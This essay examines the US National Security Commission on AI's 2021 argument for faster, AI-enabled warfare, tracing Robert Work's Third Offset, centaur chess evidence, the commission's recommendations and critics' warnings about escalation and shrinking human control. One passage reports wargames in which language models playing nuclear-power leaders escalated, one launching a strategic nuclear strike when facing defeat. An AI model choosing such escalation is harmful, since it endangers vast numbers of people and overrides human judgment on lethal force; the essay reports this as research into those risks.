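# The US National Security Commission on AI's case for faster, AI-enabled warfare

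## Who made the case, and the Pentagon ideas behind it

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that the US Congress created, argued that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what people can manage unaided. It warned that the United States could lose its military lead within a decade if its forces adopted AI too slowly.

The commission's case rests on four claims: that AI speeds up decisions, that speed wins wars, that people can keep control at that speed, and that China is the rival to fear. Supporters and critics often treat these as one claim, though one can accept the first and doubt the rest. Most of the case was older than the commission. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had been making a version of it since 2014, when he became deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian.

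### The commission

Congress created NSCAI through Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress asked for recommendations on how to advance AI to meet the country's security and defense needs. It also told the commissioners to look at the workforce, data standards, ethics and the risks of military use. Still, advice to move slowly would have been an odd response to a request for ways to advance the technology.

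Six congressional committees named twelve of the fifteen commissioners, two each and usually one from each party. Two cabinet secretaries named the other three. NSCAI lists them as follows.

| Nominated through | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| House Armed Services Committee | Eric Schmidt (chair), Eric Horvitz |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | Robert Work (vice chair), Katharina McFarland |
| House Intelligence Committee | Safra Catz, Steve Chien |
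| Senate Intelligence Committee | Chris Darby, Jason Matheny |
| House Energy and Commerce Committee | Mignon Clyburn, Andy Jassy |
| Senate Commerce Committee | José-Marie Griffiths, Ken Ford |
| Secretary of Defense James Mattis | William Mark, Andrew Moore |
| Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross | Gilman Louie |

Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. Several other commissioners held senior posts at technology companies, including Jassy at Amazon Web Services and Catz at Oracle, and critics later emphasized these industry ties. The commission started work in the spring of 2019 and issued recommendations as it went. Congress had written some of them into law by the time the commissioners approved the final report, by consensus, on 1 March 2021.

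### Decision cycles, targeting chains and battle networks

Three military terms recur throughout the dispute. The decision cycle is the repeated process of observing a situation, making sense of it, deciding what to do and acting. Officers often call it the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. In theory, a side that completes the loop faster can keep acting before its opponent has understood the situation.

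The targeting chain, or "kill chain", is narrower and covers the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. A battle network is the equipment and people that carry out those steps: a force's linked sensors, command posts and weapons, plus the supplies that keep them running.

Work gave an example from eastern Ukraine, where Russian units were combining small drones and other sensors with artillery. Ukrainian commanders told the Americans that concentrated fire fell on them within minutes of switching on a radio. The Russian battle network had completed its whole targeting chain in that time. Software can cut the sensing and sorting from minutes to seconds. Most of the remaining delay then comes from the person who must approve the shot, and much of the later argument is about that person.

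### Two offsets and a third

An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's military strengths with a technology, and ways of using it, that the opponent lacks. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its key allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the economy, so his administration threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. That threat grew less believable as the Soviets built a comparable arsenal. In 1973 the Pentagon began a planning program that turned to conventional guided missiles and bombs accurate enough to do the job of small nuclear weapons. The Pentagon would connect them to sensors that could find tank columns far behind the front.

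Work believed that both plans had succeeded, and that the second had helped to end the Cold War. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study for the research organization RAND, is more cautious. Nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of a "first offset". The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never invaded, so no one can know whether either plan would have stopped an invasion. Guided weapons did perform well against Iraq in 1991, but Iraq was a far weaker opponent. Work's colleague Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official, told the RAND researchers that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped him to inspire people.

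By 2014, Work saw that other countries had learned from 1991 too. China and Russia had spent two decades buying their own guided missiles, sensors and networks while the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he judged that they were close to parity. Greg Grant, his special assistant, explained why parity looked so dangerous in *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025). In a war over Taiwan, China would fight beside its own coast with all its forces, while American forces would have to cross the Pacific and crowd into a few ports and airfields within missile range. The Americans would be outnumbered and have a much longer supply line, so without better weapons they should expect to lose.

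In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset, an effort to find a new military advantage, which Work led. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, persuaded Work that this advantage lay in AI and autonomy. Its members told him they could not prove that the field had reached a turning point, but they all believed it had.

Unlike in the 1970s, commercial companies were now driving the technology, and rivals could buy or copy it. Work acknowledged this at the Reagan National Defense Forum in November 2015. In the transcript, the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he rules out another forty-year lead and calls the advantage temporary. The later case for haste depends heavily on this point, because if everyone can get the same technology, the only way to lead is to put it to use first.

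### Work's five building blocks

The fullest account of what he wanted to build is a speech of December 2015, which Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, organized around five kinds of technology:

- Learning machines sift intelligence for warning signs and point human analysts to what deserves a look. They also handle attacks that come too fast for people.
- Human-machine collaboration means that a computer helps a person decide. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers merge data from all around the aircraft and show the result inside the pilot's helmet.
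- Assisted human operations put aids on the soldier's body, such as wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared them to the warning chime in a car that drifts out of its lane.
- Human-machine combat teaming pairs crewed and uncrewed vehicles, as when an Apache helicopter flies with a Gray Eagle drone or one commander directs a whole swarm.
- Autonomous weapons, which he also described as "semi-autonomous", share data over a network and keep working when an enemy jams them or cuts off satellite navigation.

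All five would operate on a network that learns. Work imagined a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high, records how the ships defend themselves and detects something that isn't in its library. It sends this to a learning machine, which generates a proposed change. The commander approves an adjustment, new software goes to the next seven missiles, and the second salvo is harder to stop. The whole decision cycle, including the commander's approval, takes place between the two salvos.

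Work insisted that people were the American advantage. He guessed that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own soldiers, would move toward full automation, as he said Soviet planners had done. He thought American troops who had grown up with computers and were used to taking the initiative would get more out of the same machines. He offered this as a hypothesis, and his evidence was mostly the Soviet precedent and his own confidence in the troops.

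Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* gave the idea its lasting name. In chess, a centaur is a person and a program playing together, with the person making the final decision. In this analogy, the F-35 pilot is the human half and the aircraft is the horse. But in the same article, Work passes on a suggestion from Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the second offset, that stretches the definition. A pilot would set knobs for four uncrewed wingmen, and one setting might have an aircraft scan a sector and launch a weapon if it got no friendly identification signal. The pilot would be setting a rule in advance for the aircraft to apply to a target the pilot may never see.

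Work also openly made an exception from the start. He held that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force", yet he wanted machines to respond on their own to cyber attacks, electronic attacks, attacks on satellites and missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound. No operator can keep up with these. Military writers call this machine speed, meaning a pace of action set by software that is too fast for a person to approve each step. Work pointed to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defense system, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire if it will hit empty ground. His cases were all defensive, which makes the exception easier to accept. But the exception will grow as weapons get faster, because it depends on a lack of time, and Work himself said the time available for air defense was steadily shrinking.

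### What the chess tournament showed

Work's favorite evidence for the centaur was a story about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Work told the Reagan forum that something bigger happened in 2005, when two amateurs with three personal computers won a $20,000 tournament against supercomputers and grandmasters.

The prize was $10,000, according to ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), but the result was indeed an upset. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were club players from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that the purpose-built Hydra machines went out before the quarter-finals. Work leaves out that the grandmasters also had computers. In the final, the amateurs beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, whose team included another very strong player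 and the usual chess programs, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

The way the two men won matters more to Work's argument than the fact that they won. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or from what the programs agreed on. Each man explored different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions, and they watched for consequences beyond what the software could search. Their skill in managing the programs let them beat opponents who were far better at chess. That result is encouraging for a military that hopes to win on training and method against rivals with similar equipment.

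It did not last. By June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own had come first in the stage before the finals of the sixth such event, as ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported. In correspondence chess, players take days over a move and may use any software. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, wrote as the newly crowned world champion that strong events now regularly end without a single win. One of his own wins in the title tournament came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, he spent 37 moves coaxing an opponent into advancing one pawn, the kind of long maneuver he thinks people may still handle better than programs, but the game ended in a draw.

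All those draws do not quite prove that the person is useless, since both sides have the same help and good chess tends toward a draw. A clean test would match a person using a program against the same program alone, on equal hardware. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that human-AI collaboration was among the less explored subjects. They also warn that a person playing better with a machine does not show that the pair would beat the machine alone.

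The best evidence that pairing humans with machines can still bring gains comes from simulation. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) paired a program trained to imitate human players with a much stronger, self-taught one, and found that the pair had high potential to outperform either program alone. But Shoresh also trained a network to do what Cramton and Stephen had done in 2005, which was to judge when to trust which program. The network was better than a chess expert at judging which partner had the advantage in a given position.

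Chess therefore no longer supports the claim that a person improves the decisions of a first-rate program, at least when the person is choosing moves. Work could reply that war is unlike chess. He partly made this argument in 2015, when he said that automated systems learn from old data while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. War also has no fixed rules, and neither side can see everything. This is a reasonable defense of keeping people in the decision, but it undercuts the tournament as evidence, because if war is too different from chess for what happened after 2007 to apply, the 2005 result is a weak guide too.

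Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, raised a different set of doubts soon after Work's speech, in *Man, the Machine, and War*, published by War on the Rocks. He accepted that full automation was out of the question and that teaming might combine the strengths of people and machines, but he worried that teaming is very hard to do. Replacing people to make work easier often creates new problems, and human limits reappear at the screen where the operator uses the machine. Rivals can copy technology from the commercial market. The human contribution may also get lost, because the military must somehow put soldiers' existing knowledge and doctrine into a form that the machine can use.

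Work's side has a decent answer to the worry about copying. Paul Scharre, a former colleague of Work's at a Washington think tank, agreed in the *Centaur Army* article that anyone can duplicate software, but thought training, doctrine and experimentation much harder to reproduce. Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) later made the same point in *Weak Human, Strong Force*, predicting that the force that best uses algorithms to augment human decisions would win. Neither answer addresses the worry about losing the human half of the centaur. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* calls that outcome the minotaur, in which the machine picks the target and leaves the person little room to intervene. Nothing in Work's five building blocks prevents a centaur from becoming a minotaur as the time for each decision shrinks.

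### What became of the Third Offset

Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, and the panels he had set up to promote his ideas closed about a year later. Gentile and colleagues think the panels closed largely because he had succeeded. The 2018 National Defense Strategy put competition between states ahead of terrorism and listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most. It also called China a strategic competitor, which would have been close to heresy in Washington in 2014.

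They thought it too early to say whether the Third Offset would ever cancel out Chinese or Russian strengths. In its short life, it produced no set of capabilities that did. Their favorable verdict on its influence needs some discounting, because they relied heavily on interviews with the people who ran it, and they allow that the shift might have come without Work. They describe Work's success in convincing the Pentagon that China was the rival to plan against, which does not show that faster decisions would beat it.

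People close to him brought the ideas to the commission. Ylli Bajraktari, an aide who had helped draft the Third Offset plan in June 2014, became its executive director.

In 2025, Grant called the Third Offset a way to focus a drifting department, not a military strategy. He traces the 2018 document directly to it, and he thinks the war in Ukraine has largely proved Work right about autonomy, although the US Army in particular has been slow to follow. Grant is not a neutral observer, but he has spent two years visiting Ukrainian frontline units. The drones he describes there only partly fit the centaur model. A pilot taps a target on a screen, and an algorithm locks on and flies the drone the rest of the way, so it can keep going if jamming cuts the pilot off. The pilot still chooses the target, but Grant expects software to replace more and more of the pilot's skill, which Work was counting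 on in 2015 as the American advantage.

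## The commission's argument for fighting at machine speed

The commission took Work's ideas about battle networks and gave them a deadline and a price. Its argument runs in five steps:

1. AI shortens the targeting chain, because software can do much of the work between the sensor and the weapon.
2. People without AI cannot defend against drone swarms, missiles or cyber attacks that an enemy runs with AI.
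3. Military advantage therefore shifts from the size of a force and its stock of arms to data, networks, computing power and algorithms.
4. China is determined to lead the world in AI and could do so within a decade.
5. So the US military must be "AI-ready" by 2025, or it may lose its technical edge within the next decade.

The commissioners could cite military exercises on targeting and good documents on China's intentions. But their claim about what will win wars is a prediction, and most of their argument for urgency depends on it.

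### What the commissioners could support

The commission's most concrete claim is about targeting. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, a summary of the final report's chapter on combat, describes the usual process as a line in which data pass from a sensor through several people in turn to whatever can shoot. AI would automate some of the middle stages. Later, the line would become more like a web, with software combining data from many sensors and sending the result to any person or machine that could act on it. The summary cites two sources for this: an announcement by the Pentagon research agency DARPA and the web page of a Carnegie Mellon University project.

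NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, circulated in January 2021, offers better evidence. It cites Project Convergence, a September 2020 Army exercise that used AI at several stages of targeting. The headline of the news story the report relies on mentions both success and failure. The commissioners therefore had reason to think that AI could do these jobs, at least in a demonstration the Army had set up for itself, but they cited no comparison of targeting times before and after AI was introduced.

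In the draft, the commissioners wrote that AI would compress decisions "from minutes to seconds", but they cited no test or other source for the figure. The final report's executive summary makes the same point without a number, warning about adversaries who operate at "machine speeds".

On defense, the draft describes AI coordinating many machines that make thousands of maneuvers per second, some perhaps at hypersonic speed, too fast for any human operator to follow. The basic reasoning is sound, and air defenses such as Iron Dome already depend on it. But in 2021 the scenario was mostly a forecast. NSCAI acknowledged that AI-enabled attacks had so far been limited, and called them the tip of the iceberg. The draft's main example from a real war is Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and dive onto it) against Armenia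 in 2020. This is evidence that such weapons were spreading, but not that an AI-run swarm had overwhelmed human defenders.

The commissioners' argument about defense also supports a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. If missiles arrive too fast for people to respond, a navy needs automatic defenses. This does not show that it also needs a shorter targeting chain, which is meant to speed up its own attacks.

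The claim about military advantage has the least support. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized this line from the commission's final report: "In the future, warfare will pit algorithm against algorithm." Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, had already used the phrase in a conversation with Schmidt at the commission's 2019 conference, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech*. Shanahan expected parts of a future fight to happen in microseconds, and thought a side without algorithms would run an unacceptable risk of losing to a side that had them. A general's judgment on this is serious, but the draft offers no war, exercise or simulation in which better data beat a larger force.

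There is also a tension in the commissioners' account of how long an advantage would last. They wrote in the draft that AI tools were spreading broadly and rapidly, and that many were available to people without expertise. They could answer, as Scharre did, that skill in using software is harder to copy than the software. Yet in the executive summary they treat it as known, without giving evidence there, that AI brings "significant first-mover advantages". In 2015, Work had expected any lead to be temporary.

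The evidence of China's intent is good. The draft cites China's 2017 national plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It also cites research on the Chinese military's interest in "intelligentized" warfare, meaning war in which AI is central, and on its investment in drone swarms to challenge the US Navy. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. This evidence doesn't show whether China would succeed. Leading in AI research also wouldn't automatically give China the stronger military, because the commissioners themselves say the difficulty lies in getting armed forces to use the technology.

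The timetable also seems to be a judgment. In the draft, the commissioners reported a warning from unnamed senior military leaders that the United States would lose its technical superiority within five years if trends continued. In the executive summary, they wrote that it could lose its edge within ten years. The warning could be right even if its date is imprecise, but 2025 was a very demanding deadline to base on such a loose estimate.

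### A worked example

Suppose a force needs half an hour to hit a mobile missile launcher after finding it, including 13 minutes to pass along and analyze the data. If AI cut those 13 minutes to one, the force could hit the launcher 12 minutes sooner.

| Stage | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the target | 2 | 2 |
| Passing the data (3) and analyzing them (10) | 13 | 1 |
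| Human approval | 5 | 5 |
| Strike | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 18 |

The value of speed depends on how long the target stays in place. If the launcher drives off after 20 minutes, the slower force hits an empty field and the faster one destroys the launcher with two minutes to spare. If the target is a fixed building, both forces destroy it, and the 12 minutes saved make no difference.

The enemy can also adapt. Suppose the launcher's crew learns to leave after 15 minutes. Faster software can save at most one more minute, so the rest of the time must be saved in another stage. The strike is the longest stage, but shortening it would take money and years, because it requires a faster missile or a closer base, while shortening approval requires only an order. To catch the launcher, the commander would have to decide in about two minutes instead of five.

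Speeding up the other steps shifts the pressure to the person who gives approval. Approval took a sixth of the original half hour and takes more than a quarter of the new, shorter total, although nobody is working more slowly.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued that once a person authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, the system can complete the remaining steps alone and the person is still accountable. It called a rule requiring human approval of every step "neither realistic nor desirable", because the rule might push commanders back to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. It also argued that a system operating for a long time in a city should need human approval more often than one under the sea or in space, where there are fewer people and conditions are more predictable.

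That is a sensible way to think about risk, but the commissioners also listed the time available among the factors that decide how often a person must step in. Under that rule, a faster war justifies fewer checks. They warned that competition could favor weapons that react quickly and leave less time for oversight. Their main safeguard was existing Pentagon policy, which requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The policy's wording sets no minimum for that judgment, in time or any other measure.

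### The commission's own qualifications

The commissioners also urged caution. Their draft took its motto from the basketball coach John Wooden: "be quick, but don't hurry". They described some AI systems as narrow and brittle, able to do one task well but liable to fail when conditions change. They wanted all AI systems tested rigorously, with attention to how the systems might behave outside the test site. The commissioners thought hurrying would be dangerous if it made the public lose confidence in AI.

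The commissioners also acknowledged that adoption is hard, calling it "a slog even after the science is settled". The Pentagon's data was scattered across separate stores and often disorganized, and some had never been kept. Software updates that took hours or days in industry took months there, and even promising AI programs had not yet delivered what people hoped. These problems explain the commissioners' impatience, but they also make the deadline look doubtful. The Pentagon was unlikely to fix them, buy the new systems, test them properly and retrain its people in under five years.

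NSCAI expected AI mostly to complement people in military command. The US military works by "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates use their initiative to reach it. The commission wanted this human-centered approach to remain the standard for the foreseeable future, although it expected people to delegate more complex tasks to machines. It warned about unintended escalation but rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. It also asked the government to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

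The same commissioners told senior officials to accept more uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technology. The two views are compatible, but someone has to decide how much testing is enough when testing causes delay, and the motto does not help with that decision.

### What the commission asked for

NSCAI defines an AI-ready military as one whose troops have basic digital skills and which has the networks and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations.

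- The Pentagon should spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. It was spending about $1.5 billion, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).
- At least 3.4% of the defense budget should go to science and technology, according to the draft. The share at the time was about 3%.
- DARPA should get $500 million for AI in fiscal year 2022 and $4.6 billion in later years, in the tally by Federal Budget IQ (2021).
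- By the end of 2021, the Pentagon should set performance goals for AI readiness and define a network that all the services can use.
- Existing programs should be able to work with a shared digital system by 2025 wherever possible, and each combatant command (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field) should have its own software team.
- The services should retire equipment that is poorly suited to AI-enabled war. Before paying for a new program, they should consider whether AI could do the job.
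- A new Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve corps should supply technical staff. The commissioners considered the lack of talent the greatest obstacle to the 2025 goal.
- The United States should help allies adopt compatible systems, so that their forces can still fight together.

NSCAI proposed spending more on the civilian side, where it wanted the government to double funding for non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they sought for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow.

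Much of the list concerns data stores, common standards, and hiring and purchasing rules. Most of these changes would be worth making even if the claim about speed and victory were wrong, because messy data and slow software hurt a military at any pace of war. The case for moving money out of ships, aircraft and tanks depends more on that claim. If the size of a force still decides wars, retiring equipment to pay for AI could leave the United States weaker.

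### The 2025 deadline and the push that followed

The commissioners wanted the military to be AI-ready by 2025 but left the Pentagon to set the performance goals, so whether the military met the deadline depends partly on how "AI-ready" is defined.

Schmidt's own circle acted as if the job were unfinished. In October 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that carries on the commission's work. Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, runs it, and Work joined the board. As Donald Trump prepared to return to office, SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* urged him to ensure that the military "opens up a commanding lead" in innovation and lethality, particularly over China's forces. It described AI and digital warfare as ground still to "seize and hold". SCSP exists to promote competition with China, so it has reasons to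 keep raising the alarm, but the memorandum's wording suggests that it did not consider the goal nearly met.

Access to software, one part of the goal, came very late. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff. This falls far short of using AI throughout operations, and access to a chatbot does not give staff the digital skills the commissioners had in mind.

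The Pentagon released a new AI strategy in January 2026, and a presidential memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, followed in June. In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and for the Pentagon to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. That target concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts software, not how fast officers make decisions in battle, although people arguing for machine speed often conflate the two.

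Thirty days also leaves little time for the testing that the commissioners wanted. A model that works well in an office may still be brittle when an enemy is trying to fool it. Hegseth's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding AI that does not behave quite as intended. The commissioners also worried about delay, but they followed Wooden's advice to "be quick" without hurrying, and the strategy puts much less weight on the second part.

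### Where Schmidt and Work have moved

Work's position on human control had loosened by the time the commission finished. In 2015 he made exceptions only for defense. Under the 2021 report, which he signed as vice chair, a person could authorize an attack on a group of targets and leave the remaining steps to the machine, and the report doesn't limit this to defense. Work could fairly say that a human still makes the decision, but it now comes earlier and covers more, which is close to Kaminski's idea of the pilot setting knobs in advance.

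Schmidt has become more confident about automation in battle. In August 2025 he and Greg Grant, Work's former special assistant, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Dawn of Automated Warfare" that AI would be the key to victory in Ukraine and elsewhere. The essay continues the commission's 2021 argument, now with the war in Ukraine as evidence.

Schmidt has changed his emphasis when discussing the most powerful AI. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. The three warned that if one country tried to gain sole control of it, rivals would see a threat to their survival and might sabotage the project. They therefore opposed a US government crash program to build it first, like the wartime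 program to build the atomic bomb.

Schmidt still wants the United States to compete hard, including in drones and chips, so he has not given up the case for faster adoption. But he now accepts that a large enough lead could provoke the attack it was supposed to deter. This is in tension with the 2021 report's confidence in first-mover advantages. The report treats a bigger lead as safer and does not specify when that stops being true.

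## The critics' arguments and the commission's replies

### Less time to stop a war

Arms control experts met the commission's representatives in November 2020, before it finished its report. They argued that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, a battle could move too fast for anyone to follow. They warned that one side might then escalate unintentionally, perhaps even to nuclear weapons. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, found that the commission took up all of the experts' recommendations in some form.

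Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, had made the general case in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". He returned to it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He warns that even if no machine controls its nuclear weapons, a government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly may plan to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, or give local commanders advance permission to fire them. Both policies save time but make a mistaken launch more likely. Hurried leaders also rely more on snap judgments.

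The commissioners conceded much of this criticism. They expected AI to reduce "the time and space available for de-escalatory measures" but still wanted the United States to adopt it faster.

Horowitz himself gives the best reply, arguing that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, so they have strong reasons not to automate the most dangerous decisions. Nuclear powers also already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional battle, and software that detects a missile launch sooner gives a leader longer to think. He believes the outcome will depend largely on whether each country trusts its nuclear forces to survive a first strike, but says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

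The argument about extra time is good for early warning but weaker for attack, because a force that finds a target 12 minutes faster will usually want to strike that much sooner.

The commission proposed several remedies, with mixed results.

| Remedy | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons | The Pentagon promised a "human in the loop" in its 2022 nuclear review. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024. |
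| Talks with Russia and China about AI and crises | Washington suspended its strategic talks with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. US and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in May 2024. |
| Automatic "tripwires" that stop systems from escalating without a person's approval | The three countries appear to have made no public agreement. |
| An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on a 1972 naval accord | Horowitz was still describing it as a proposal in 2026. |
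| International standards for military AI | Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration that Washington issued in 2023. |

The nuclear pledge is the clearest success, although Horowitz lists only the United States, Britain, France and China as having made one, not Russia. The pledge also addresses a fairly unlikely danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine, and that AI raises the risk of war by making people more likely to start one. A president with four minutes to decide would still meet the pledge's requirement to keep a human in the loop.

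Tripwires would deal with speed more directly. But the commissioners gave only one specific case, the use of nuclear weapons, and did not say which conventional attacks should also trigger a stop. A tripwire also slows down the side that installs it, and neither side could easily check that the other had installed one.

### What the wargames found

The best-known early evidence is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players acted out a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and its allies all had many autonomous systems. According to a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, people made most of the decisions on the American and Japanese side, while machines did much of the work at the front. In the game, China left many decisions to AI, but people still crewed its ships and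 submarines.

China followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Nobody had died when Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

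RAND concluded from its wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves suggests that other causes mattered at least as much. The Americans misread the blockade, China seems to have treated attacks on empty ships and aircraft as low-stakes, and people, not software, decided to sink the submarine. The game also partly supports the commission's case, because the more cautious American and Japanese arrangement left them reacting to China. This was a single game, and different players might have produced a different outcome.

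A larger set of games provides evidence against this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that a Washington think tank ran as a randomized trial in early 2023. Different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy. However, the trial was about uncertainty over a rival's AI, so it provides little evidence about what happens when players have less time.

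In a game that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in the fall of 2025, players acting as Chinese commanders had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could defend a whole fleet. Keating (2026) reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that every group kept the system in a mode that required a human order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. This supports Horowitz's view that commanders dislike giving up control. Despite the players' precaution, the game's script had the system malfunction and kill Americans.

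The most direct evidence on time pressure comes from games without human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with deadlines. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero in open-ended games to 75% in those with deadlines. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant defeat. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games.

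So a deadline can change how a model behaves, which matters if commanders start asking models for advice. But the deadline was only part of the story and didn't limit the models' time to reason, and the games with deadlines also involved different crises. It is also hard to draw conclusions about people from these games. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game with AI players, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why such models escalate.

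### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue in their 2022 article "Prediction and Judgment" that a faster picture of the battlefield is useful only if someone can decide what to do about it. They define prediction as using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, and judgment as deciding what matters, such as how bad it would be to hit a bus by mistake. AI makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable because someone must decide how much each new prediction matters.

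Suppose software gives a probability *p* that a vehicle is a launcher rather than a bus. Let *B* be the benefit of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of hitting a bus. On average, a strike does more good than harm only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). A commander who thinks the harm is nine times the benefit should fire only if *p* is above 90%, while one who gives them equal weight would fire whenever *p* is above 50%.

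Better software can give a more accurate *p* sooner, but it can't settle how much a bus full of civilians matters. The right values may also change within minutes, for example if the vehicle parks beside a hospital or the two governments agree to talk.

Something like this happened in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system indicated an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead, and he was right. A better system might not have raised the false alarm, but someone would still have had to decide how sure to be before passing on a warning that could start a nuclear war.

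Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes data and human judgment more valuable, so enemies will try to corrupt the data and confuse the people making the judgments. They therefore expect wars with AI to involve more confusion and argument than the commission's picture of machine-speed warfare suggests.

NSCAI's partial answer was to have a human commander weigh civilian harm against military advantage and the machine carry out the commander's directions. In effect, the commander chooses *B* and *C* beforehand, which works badly if the situation changes after the commander gives directions. It works well for a missile heading toward a ship, where there is little to weigh. Goldfarb and Lindsay also think automation suits tasks with good data and clear goals.

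The commissioners could add that many terrible mistakes are failures of prediction. They cited a study of Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians. Software that identified targets better could save many lives, even if it did not improve judgment. This is a strong reason to want accurate software, but it does not justify striking sooner.

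### Suchman's six premises

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied computing and war since the 1980s, thinks the commissioners left the most important questions out of their report. She identified six premises that they never examined, and explained them to Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*:

1. Security comes from military dominance, and dominance comes from leading in AI. Suchman points out that the United States already spends as much on defense as the next ten countries together, and she doubts that dominance makes Americans safer.
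2. The commission was independent. Many of its members came from companies and universities that benefit from spending on AI.
3. AI is a coherent technology. She considers it largely a marketing term for data analysis, and recalls that General Shanahan struggled to define it and fell back on the recommendations of Netflix and Amazon.
4. The United States is in an arms race with China. In her view, talk of a race leads to the very investments that create one.
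5. More money will fix AI's weaknesses. The commissioners treat each limitation as a reason to invest, never as a reason to stop.
6. Autonomous weapons are inevitable. Automation speeds up war, and people then cite the speed as a reason for more automation.

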